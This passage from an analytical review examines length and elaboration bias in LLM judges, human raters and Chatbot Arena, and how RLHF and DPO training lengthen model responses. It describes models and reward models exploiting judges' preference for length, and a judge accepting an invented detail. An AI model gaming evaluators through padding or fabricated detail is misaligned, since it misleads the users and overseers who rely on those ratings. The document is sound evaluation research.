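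### Elaboration without new information

GPT-4o-mini did much worse when the extra text looked substantial. When Xu and colleagues gave it pairs of responses with equal content, it preferred the elaborated one in 100% of them. The clauses added in their main experiment contained no new information, but they sounded authoritative, which made them harder to dismiss than a repeated sentence. For example, a response might state that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, and then add that this is a well-established principle with important practical implications.

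GPT-4o-mini penalised one kind of extra length and rewarded another, so a judge can pass the repeated-list test and still have a strong length bias when the responses it compares have equal content.

To compare fifteen judges, the researchers built responses to factual questions from a bank of true and false statements. Every response had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. About half of the responses, chosen independently of quality, also had the empty elaboration. Each set had 30 responses, five of which were fully correct. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers estimated c for each judge. They also ranked the responses by each judge's uncorrected verdicts and counted how many of the five correct ones came in the top five. The results for nine of the judges are below.

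| Judge | Sets tested | Estimated credit for elaboration (c) | Correct responses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% |
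| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% |

The cheaper judges at the top of the table gave elaboration enough credit to rank flawed responses above correct ones. On average, GPT-4o-mini put fewer than three of the five correct responses in its top five. The stronger judges put all five there, and their estimated credit for elaboration was smaller.

The values of c are better for comparing judges than for measuring the size of the bias. Under the model, a c of 0.98 gives the elaborate one of two equally good responses a 73% chance of winning, but GPT-4o-mini chose it every time in the direct test. The estimates also assume that elaboration is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues made that true in this benchmark, but it wouldn't be true of most ordinary responses. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are preliminary because each comes from a single set.

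A judge can rank all five correct responses above the flawed ones and still prefer the more elaborate of any two equally correct responses. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have moderately positive values of c, may be doing this. Even a small preference for elaboration can affect the win rates of aligned models, because many comparisons are between two acceptable responses and the preference can decide them.

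### Five judges and three prompts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used longer and more natural expansions. His dataset has 375 controlled pairs covering several kinds of bias, and 50 of them test whether judges favour an expanded response. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short response and an expansion meant to add detail without new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The correct verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

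Another 25 pairs test whether judges notice missing content. Each pair contains a complete response and the same response cut off after about 40% of its length. The complete responses average 485 words. The last column shows how often judges preferred the complete response.

| Judge | Bias, minimal prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Bias, combined prompt | Preferred complete response, minimal prompt |
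|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes from the results with the minimal prompt that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalise filler but reward real completeness. The first claim is well supported, at least for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the second is too strong. GPT-4o's score of −0.04 comes from a net difference of two pairs in 50, and Claude's −0.12 from six. The margin of error for 50 pairs can be as large as 0.28 either way, so both scores are compatible with indifference or a mild preference for length. The truncated pairs don't rule out a preference for length either, because a judge that always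 chose the longer response would get them all right.

GPT-4o's score also depends on the prompt. It rose from near zero with the minimal prompt to +0.26 when GPT-4o had to analyse the responses step by step before its verdict, and to +0.28 with a combined prompt that also asked for scores on criteria such as completeness and depth of reasoning. Published evaluations tend to use prompts closer to these two, such as the MT-Bench judge prompt, which asks for an explanation first. GPT-4o probably favoured longer responses more in such evaluations than its score with the minimal prompt suggests.

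The two 2026 studies don't fully agree about strong judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of the highest scores in Soumik's table but a low value of c in the fifteen-judge study. The single set behind that value could be unrepresentative, or a fluent expansion nearly three times as long may be more persuasive than stock clauses, but in either case a judge's capability doesn't guarantee its neutrality.

A preference for formatting can also look like a preference for length, since long responses often have headings and bullet points. GPT-4o-mini preferred the formatted version of the same content in every pair that Xu and colleagues tested. In Soumik's pairs, Llama, Claude and the two Gemini models strongly favoured formatted text over plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, but GPT-4o scored only +0.10. Two human annotators chose the formatted version in 57% of a sample of these pairs, a much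 weaker preference than most of the judges showed.

In 16 of the study's 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. An earlier analysis distorted the scores by recording which position the judge preferred instead of checking which response was longer. Soumik corrected the scores, but the paper's list of main claims still includes a negative bias in every model, which the corrected scores contradict.

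### When people preferred the shorter response

In a second experiment, Saito and colleagues measured GPT-4's length bias by comparing its judgments with human votes. They had it judge pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had already marked the better one. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but its disagreement rate was 32.8 percentage points higher when they had chosen the shorter one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 points.

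The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 favours length more than people do. It probably does, but the score alone doesn't show this, because people also tended to choose the longer conversation. Suppose two raters each choose the longer response on 70% of pairs, at random. The second rater disagrees 30% of the time when the first chooses the longer response, and 70% of the time when the first chooses the shorter one. The score is then 70 − 30 = 40 points, even though both raters favour length equally.

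Whether GPT-4 favoured length more than people did therefore depends on how strongly people favoured it, which Saito and colleagues plot without giving an overall number. If people chose the longer conversation in 60% of pairs and GPT-4 disagreed with them on 20% of those, it would have disagreed on about 53% of the pairs where people chose the shorter one. It would then have chosen the longer one 69% of the time, more often than people did. But if people chose the longer one in 70% of pairs and GPT-4 disagreed on 25% of those, it would have chosen the longer one 70% of the time, the same as people.

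*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of judges across many languages, found that both people and the judge slightly preferred longer responses, people slightly more so. The judge chose the longer response about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Above 100 words the preference weakened, perhaps because very long responses in some languages contained gibberish. A judge can therefore favour longer responses without having a length bias, if bias is measured against human votes.

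#### Length or information?

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same gap as in the HH-RLHF experiment, with a newer model and a different task. GPT-4o judged pairs of responses to questions about images. It agreed with people 32.9 percentage points more often when people preferred the longer response than when they preferred the shorter one.

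They argue that the preference for longer responses is really a preference for information. In one of their examples, a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph, but the name isn't visible. One response says so, while the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second response, although the same model had answered that the name couldn't be determined when it was given the question itself.

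When people preferred the more informative response, GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points, so length does not explain most of GPT-4o's preference for informative responses. The comparison is partly circular, because GPT-4o also decided which response was more informative (without seeing the image), and any quirk in how it judges informativeness would affect both those labels and its agreement with people.

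In another test, GPT-4o first wrote its own response to use as a reference, and the length gap fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points. GPT-4o seems to rely on length partly because it doesn't check the content, and a reference makes checking easier. But its agreement with people also fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%, partly because it began to reject valid details that the reference had left out.

These results are consistent with judges treating padding and elaboration differently. Repeating a list adds words but no apparent information, so it does little to improve a response's rating. An invented park name or an authoritative clause appears to add information, and judges often accept it without checking.

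#### Errors that only look like length bias

Xu and colleagues also looked for length bias in LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs with human labels. In Neighbor, one of the parts where the worse response is deliberately the more attractive one, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response in 40% of pairs, while humans preferred it in only 13%. They conclude that the judge is biased towards longer responses.

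The figures don't show this. The labels favor the shorter response in about 87% of these pairs, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels on only 58%. A judge that was equally accurate whichever response was longer would, at 58% agreement, choose the longer one in 0.13 × 0.58 + 0.87 × 0.42 = 44% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did. Any judge that is often wrong on these pairs will choose too many long responses, because the shorter one is usually right. Adjusting for length and formatting raised the agreement to 86%, but always choosing the shorter response would do about as well.

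On the ordinary pairs in the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response 55% of the time and humans preferred it 56% of the time. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours elaboration comes from the pairs with equal content, where this preference is much stronger.

Pairs that people have called a tie avoid this problem, because neither response is the right choice. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs to test judges that listen to spoken responses, and every judge significantly favoured the longer response. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of models still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the preference for length didn't favour particular models. In a comparison with a baseline, it would favour one model if that model's responses were consistently longer.

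### Is length bias gone in 21 newer judges?

Norman and colleagues report the most optimistic result. They measured length bias on MT-Bench for the 21 judges described earlier by correlating the difference in length between the two responses in each comparison with the judge's verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two move together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o at 0.0031 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.0032.

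Norman and colleagues conclude that judges' sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. They caution that they used one judge prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim the bias has disappeared for other prompts or tasks. Even so, they suggest that people who validate judges no longer need to emphasize length bias much.

A more basic problem concerns the order of the responses. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the correlation pooled all the verdicts. If a judge prefers a 300-word response to a 200-word one in both runs, the correlation depends on how the researchers recorded the second run.

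| | Shown first | Verdict by position | Length difference, first minus second | Length difference by original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 300 words | First (+1) | +100 | +100 |
| Second run | 200 words | Second (−1) | −100 | +100 |

Suppose a judge always chooses the longer response. If the length difference and the verdict both follow the order shown, they have the same sign in both runs, and the correlation reveals the preference for length. Recording both by the original labels also works. But if the length difference follows the original labels while the verdict is recorded by position, the two runs cancel out and the correlation is zero. Norman and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

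The two runs seem to have cancelled out, because the correlations are so close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, even for a judge whose verdicts did not depend on length. It would therefore be surprising for the correlations of 21 different judges all to fall within 0.011 of zero. If the runs did cancel out, only pairs whose verdict changed with the order would contribute, and we would expect correlations of roughly a few thousandths.

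The correlations are also hard to reconcile with how often the judges agreed with people. Suppose MT-Bench voters preferred the longer response 62% of the time, as the human majority did in the AlpacaEval data. A judge that agreed with them 83% of the time, whether they preferred the longer or the shorter response, would choose the longer one in 58% of pairs (0.62 × 0.83 + 0.38 × 0.17). The correlation between its verdicts and which response was longer would be about 0.16, many times higher than any in the study.

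Under those assumptions, the correlation could be near zero only if the judge's disagreements with people tended to favor shorter responses. The judge would have to disagree with people on about 23% of the pairs where they chose the longer response and only 7% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. All 21 judges would need to do this, by almost exactly the amount that brings the correlation to zero. Saito and Zou found the opposite pattern of disagreement for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The MT-Bench voters may have cared less about length than the AlpacaEval workers, which would make a low correlation less surprising, but it wouldn't explain why the correlations are so much closer to zero than chance would normally allow.

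Until someone confirms how the runs were combined, these correlations shouldn't count as evidence that newer judges ignore length. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would make this easy to check. Even a correctly calculated correlation wouldn't show whether the judges were responding to length or to better content.

### Which claims hold for old and current judges?

The evidence indicates that the GPT-4 of 2023 tended to choose longer responses to writing prompts but was good at rejecting lists that repeated themselves. It probably favoured length more than people did when judging conversations. None of these studies had the original GPT-4 judge the helpfulness of elaborate and plain versions of the same content, so it is uncertain whether it would have rewarded convincing but empty elaboration. The results for GPT-4o-mini and for GPT-4o with fuller prompts are a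 reason to suspect that it would have.

Not all newer judges favour longer responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards plain responses, and several stronger judges gave little credit for elaboration on factual questions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured expanded responses in a different test, and GPT-4o favoured length only with some prompts. Anyone reporting length bias therefore needs to name the judge, the prompt and the kind of extra text.

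A team can run this test on its own judge without human raters. The team would write longer versions of about 100 of the baseline's responses without adding facts, then have the judge compare each pair in both orders, using the same prompt as in the real evaluation. A person should read a sample of the longer versions first, because if one adds something useful, a fair preference for it would look like bias.

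## Do people prefer longer responses too, and when is that a mistake?

People also tend to prefer longer responses. The human raters in AlpacaFarm chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and votes from chat users in 2024 and 2025 show the same tendency. The preference is a mistake when the extra text is false, empty or more than the user wanted. Votes don't record whether any of these applied, so an automated judge that copies human votes will also copy the mistakes.

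### What people choose

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. Crowdworkers chose responses containing lists 69% of the time and simulated raters 63%. The 64% isn't a clean measure of GPT-4's preference for length, because the pool of simulated raters mixed three OpenAI models and included one GPT-4 judge told to prefer long responses and another told to prefer short ones.

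The crowdworkers had to choose even when two responses differed by little more than punctuation, and in about 18% of cases they marked the chosen response as only slightly better. If length played no part in those cases, they picked the longer response about 65% of the time in the rest. Their guidelines mentioned helpfulness, accuracy, natural language and personal taste, and gave repetition as an example of unnatural writing. Dubois and colleagues list the preference for longer responses as a possible bias, and caution that a small group of crowdworkers may not represent people in general.

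Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 public preference datasets in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* and found that the preferred responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. But not all of these datasets record human preferences. One takes its preferred responses from GPT-4, and another gets its labels from a reward model.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also reports a preference for longer responses, with newer models. Users of the company's chat application compared pairs of responses during their ordinary conversations. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If a response's position on screen didn't affect users' choices, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer response won about 77% of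 the rest.

Those figures don't separate length from quality, so Scale AI also estimated the effect of length together with each model's strength. Users still favoured longer responses. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often gives long responses, from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. In 2024, the group that ran the site added the style of the responses to the calculation and published the results in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The chance that model A beats model B becomes:

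P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The four z terms measure how the two responses differ in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The γ terms are the weights that voters appear to give those differences. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes.

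Each difference is relative. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then normalises. A response of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while 520 tokens count as almost the same as 500. (The length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues devised for AlpacaEval applies a related regression to a judge's verdicts.)

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
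|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the regression, length has eight times the weight of lists. If a normalised difference of 1 means one standard deviation, as is usual, a response longer than its rival by that amount would win 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. The same difference in lists would give a win rate of 51%. When length is left out of the regression, the weight of lists more than triples, presumably because longer responses tend to contain more lists. The AlpacaFarm workers' preference for lists may also have been partly a preference for length.

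The adjustment changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both | Hard prompts, original and adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
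| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Two small models lost the most, and Claude 3 Opus gained six places overall. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rises substantially, but its overall rank doesn't change after the full adjustment. Ranks are a coarse measure here because five models originally shared sixth place, so a small change in score could move a model past several others.

LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Since the strength scores already account for how good each model is on average, the weight for length comes mostly from prompts where one model's response was unusually long compared with the other's. This can happen for a good reason, such as working through a reasoning problem step by step, or because the other model refused, since refusals are usually short. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a researcher who read GPT-4o mini's comparisons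 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that GPT-4o mini often used lists and that Claude refused some prompts. If voters rejected a refusal because it was unhelpful, the regression would still attribute some of that loss to length, and adjusting for length would then remove a real difference in quality.

Style control has since become part of the site's method. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as one use of the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into rankings. A later version, introduced in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone. A paper that validates a judge against Arena therefore needs to specify whether it used the adjusted ranking, because even a judge that matched every vote would disagree with the adjusted ranking.

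### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers can measure a judge's length bias against careful expert judgment, as well as against the two standards described earlier, human votes and pairs with equal content. The same pair of responses can get a different verdict under each standard.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response reads: "Boil it for 11 minutes, then cool it in cold water." The other repeats this and adds: "Timing matters a great deal with eggs, and getting it right makes all the difference." Of 100 voters, 70 prefer the longer response because it seems friendlier and more thorough. A cookery teacher prefers the shorter one because the extra sentence wastes the reader's time. The two responses tie on content alone because they give the same instructions.

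| Judge's verdict | Compared with the votes | Compared with the expert | Compared with equal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | No bias | Favours length | Favours length |
| Shorter is better | Favours brevity | No bias | Favours brevity |
| Tie | Favours brevity | Favours length | No bias |

Whatever the judge decides, it is unbiased by one standard and biased by the other two.

Now suppose the extra sentence claims that brown eggs need two minutes longer than white ones. A voter who doesn't know this is false may take it for a useful detail. The teacher would mark the response down more firmly than before. The equal-content standard no longer applies, because the two responses say different things.

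A developer who wants to predict which model users will choose should compare the judge's choices with people's votes, even if the voters have poor taste. That comparison can't show whether the preferred response is accurate. Someone who knows the subject or checks the claims has to determine that. Pairs of responses with the same content show whether wording alone affects a judge's choice, but most real pairs also differ in content, and the equal-content pairs don't show how much a useful extra detail should count.

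### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues argue that length helps a response mainly because longer responses carry more information. They divide the quality of a response, as a particular judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the prompt. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is more varied and less redundant, and tends to rise with length. The response with the higher quality wins the comparison.

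The researchers tested the two parts separately on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. To vary desirability, they had GPT-4 Turbo write responses that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the entropy close to the baseline's. All of these had win rates well below 50%. Prompts that asked for logical or relevant responses raised the win rate. The researchers also pasted the same response three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and these repeated responses also won less than half the time.

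The study varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed responses. A third prompt, called Quality Enhancement, asked for detail, relevance and logic. Twenty-five people who work in the tech industry and know language models also compared the responses, with five assigned to each part of the dataset. The last two columns of the table below use baseline responses of matched length.

| GPT-4 Turbo's responses | Win rate, judge | Win rate, people | Matched length, judge | Matched length, people |
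|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

People disliked the concise responses even more than the judge did. The judge rated all three sets of responses, short and long, 3 to 5 points higher than people did. The same was true of five of the six sets tested with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Measured against human votes, GPT-4 Turbo showed little sign of favouring length in this study. The raters preferred detail, though their expertise may make them unlike ordinary users.

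The study gives stronger evidence that people and GPT-4 prefer detailed responses than that information is the reason, because asking for detail changes a response's length, content and tone at once. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write responses under five different word limits and compared them with the standard baseline, which averages 364 words.

| Word limit | Average words | Entropy | Win rate, judge |
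|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, each extra hundred words adds less entropy than the one before and raises the win rate by less, as the theory predicts. But the logarithm of the word count fits these win rates at least as well as entropy does, so we can't tell from them whether the judge was responding to information or to length.

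The longest responses have the highest entropy but a lower win rate than the 708-word ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency. That is plausible, although the drop is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Their explanation also implies that desirability depends on length in practice, even though they define it as independent of length. Because they didn't measure desirability separately, they can attribute a rise in the win rate to information and a fall to desirability, which makes the theory hard to refute.

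Entropy also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. The sentence about brown eggs would add about as much information mass as a correct sentence of similar length and variety. So information mass is closer to how much information a response appears to contain than to how much a reader learns from it.

### Comparing responses of matched length

Hu and colleagues built the benchmark *AdapAlpaca* from this idea. It replaces AlpacaEval's single baseline response to each instruction with five, one for each word limit in the table above. The judge compares a 150-word response with the baseline of under 200 words, and a 650-word response with the one of 600 to 800 words. The baselines are saved, so researchers can reuse them with a newer judge.

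Matching the length raised the win rate of the concise responses from 16% to 28% and lowered that of the detailed ones from 66% to 55%. The detailed responses kept about a third of their lead over 50%, so they seem to have had some advantage over baseline responses of similar length. With matched lengths, the judge's win rates were within about 1 point of people's, a gap that chance alone could easily cause with 805 prompts.

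The lengths are matched only approximately, so a response of 210 words could be compared with one of 390. GPT-4 Turbo may also write less well under a word limit. The baseline responses of 200 to 400 words were nearly as long as the originals but won only 47.3% of comparisons with them, although that shortfall could be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is that *AdapAlpaca* can't penalise a model for choosing the wrong length. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive, and the model replies with an essay of more than 500 words. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the essay to AlpacaEval's shorter baseline response, while people preferred the shorter one because the question didn't need an essay. When the baseline was another long essay, GPT-4 Turbo and people agreed, but people could no longer choose the short response they had preferred. *AdapAlpaca* can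 show which model writes better at a given length, but a team would need another test to find out whether its model writes too much.

### Do longer responses deserve to win?

A longer response should win if it tells the user more of what they wanted to know, and treating that preference as bias would penalise helpful models. But this assumes the extra claims are true. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a response with 5 claims is free of errors 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and one with 15 claims only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The longer response still contains about 14 true claims on average, compared with fewer than 5 in the shorter one.

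Whether the longer response is better depends on how much harm an error does. If 95% of the extra claims are true, they are worth having unless one false claim does more harm than 19 true ones do good. That is unlikely for ideas about what to see in Hawaii, but quite possible for drug doses. If only 80% are true, the threshold falls from 19 to 4. A rater who checks nothing will count every claim as true and prefer the longer response in all of these cases.

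Extra length may also be a sign of lower accuracy. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models often used more words than needed, even when told to be concise. The wordier responses were often less accurate, and wordiness was associated with signs of uncertainty in the model. The claims a long response adds may therefore be less reliable than those a short one would have included.

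Some evidence suggests that raters reward signs of substance without checking the substance itself. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed responses, and reported a worrying bias in how the evaluations treated factual errors. Scale AI found that users favoured responses that took longer to load, even though waiting doesn't help them. The company suggests that users may associate the wait with more thorough work, but some unmeasured difference between the models could also explain the preference. Model judges can make the same mistake. Borisov and colleagues describe work by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong responses to short correct ones on problems that required no calculation.

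Users often ask questions because they don't know the answers, which makes it difficult for them to check whether a response is correct. They can more easily judge whether it was the right length or covered what they had in mind. Their votes are therefore fairly good evidence of how much detail they want, but weaker evidence of whether the details are right. Coding is a partial exception because users can run the code, but it made up only 12.4% of Scale AI's prompts.

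### When people want a short response

People prefer longer responses on average, but the preference probably reverses for some questions. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and wanted complex ones only when the subject required them. They also cite a 2021 study that linked lower mental effort in chatbot conversations with more positive attitudes among users, though it predates the current kind of chatbot.

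The YapBench benchmark has 304 prompts for which a very short response is enough. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command. The other 60 are empty or unclear, so the model should only acknowledge them or ask what the user means. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest response that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many extra characters each model used. Among 76 models, the typical excess varied by a factor of about ten. The researchers judged sufficiency themselves and didn't ask users to compare the short responses with longer ones, so YapBench doesn't measure how much people mind the extra length.

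Scale AI's votes are the better evidence of what users chose in 2025, and users favoured longer responses even though most of the prompts were conversational and not very difficult. But the company reports the effect for all prompts together, which could hide a preference for shorter responses on some of them. Suppose users prefer the longer response 75% of the time on prompts that call for detail, and 35% of the time on prompts that need only a fact or a command. If 70% of prompts call for detail, users will choose the longer response 63% of the time overall (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.35), close to the AlpacaFarm figure.

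A judge that chose the longer response 63% of the time on both kinds of prompt would match that total exactly. But it would choose the longer response 28 percentage points more often than the voters did on the simple prompts, and 12 points less often on the others. Its win rates would therefore be too high for a model that pads its responses to simple questions.

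## How much of an aligned model's gain comes from longer responses?

Longer responses account for anywhere from nearly all of the gain to none of it. In an early RLHF experiment on question answering, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length. But in a 2024 study, two training methods raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate by 13 and 15 points while its responses became slightly shorter. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction for length to a published win rate, and need to know how long the responses were before and after training.

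### From preference data to longer responses

Length can affect a win rate in four steps. Raters more often choose the longer of two responses. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer responses higher. Training a language model to raise this score then makes its responses longer. A judge that also favours length prefers these longer responses, which raises the model's win rate.

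*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the first three steps using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of responses to open-ended questions. Stack has responses to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD has dialogues in which a model wrote both responses, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. The table gives lengths in tokens and the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

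| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Length before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 68 |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer responses, yet its reward model's scores tracked length most closely and its responses grew the most. The reward model seems to have learned little besides length. It matched the human choices 61.5% of the time, only six points better than always picking the longer response. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. They found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions tended to follow length even when they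 were wrong.

DPO can also turn a small length difference in the training data into a large increase in response length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the models' responses were about twice as long as the preferred or rejected ones.

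Park and colleagues explain this through the reward that DPO implies, which is high when the trained model gives a response a much higher probability than the starting model does. Length had little relation to this reward within the preference data, but explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own responses. They conclude that the preference for length emerges when a model goes beyond its training data. Part of the correlation is automatic, though, because the implied reward adds up one term per token, and these terms are positive on average for text sampled from the trained model. Longer responses would therefore tend to get higher rewards even if training had not favoured length.

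Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13-billion-parameter models as evidence of how response length affects GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4's win rates for these models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. This doesn't show how much of the win rates was due to length, because the better models may also have given more information.

### What remains at matched length

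To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. They averaged these rises, giving more weight to bands with more responses, and divided the result by the total rise in reward. The rise within bands was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is imprecise because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bands. A second run penalized departures from the starting model more strongly, which kept responses shorter, and 15% of the gain remained after controlling for length. Length therefore explains most of the WebGPT gain in both runs. The remaining share may be higher on Stack partly because responses there were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

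These are shares of the gain in reward, which isn't the same as a win rate. To see what length alone could do for a win rate, the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when a response reaches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average length in brackets.

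| Responses | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones, given a margin of error of roughly four points on each win rate. A reader couldn't tell from these win rates alone whether a model had learned from preference data or a length target.

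However, the judges did not simply choose the longer response. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-trained model's, but these won only about half of their comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the length-trained model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, responses on RLCD grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

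The researchers also found one clear case of improvement without longer responses. On Stack, they trained a reward model on balanced data and used it for PPO. The resulting model beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons, although its responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and were shorter than even the starting model's. The same method failed on RLCD, where the new model won only 44% of comparisons. None of the fixes the researchers tried worked on all three datasets.

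### Penalising length in DPO

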